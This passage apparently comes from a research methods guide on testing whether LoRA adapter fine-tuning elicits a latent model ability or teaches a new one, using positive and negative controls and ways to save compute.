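These conclusions depend on how well the controls resemble the target. An adapter that fails to learn 10,000 random facts may still be large enough to learn a one-page procedure, so a target that might be a procedure needs a new rule as its negative control. The case for elicitation is stronger when the target's performance curve stays close to that of the locked ability at every adapter size than when the two match at one size. If the target improves only at sizes where the adapter can also store invented facts, the result looks more like teaching.

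### When compute is short

Prompting the base model with a few worked examples requires no training and should come first. If it already performs as well as full fine-tuning, the experimenter has direct evidence of the ability and needs no adapter. Scoring held-out forms also requires no further training, only running models that already exist.

Sweeping the learning rate for full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, but a match means little without it. Three rates around a tenth of the LoRA adapter's best rate are a reasonable minimum, with more if the best of the three is the highest or lowest. The experimenter can save compute by training one very small adapter instead of adapters of many sizes. Choosing a task with a large gap between the base model and full fine-tuning also helps, because a wider margin for counting the results as a match can then be acceptable, and a wider margin requires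 fewer seeds.

The two controls need not be run at the same time. If the adapter matches full fine-tuning on the target task, the experimenter should run the negative control, because the main doubt is whether the adapter could have learned the task from scratch. If the adapter fails to match, the positive control matters more, because the doubt is whether the adapter could have brought out any hidden ability. The experimenter should write down this plan and build both controls before seeing the result, so that the result cannot influence how hard the controls are.

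If even three full fine-tuning runs cost too much, the experimenter can run the whole protocol on a smaller model from the same family. The conclusion then applies only to the smaller model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that models of different sizes can respond very differently to the same training.
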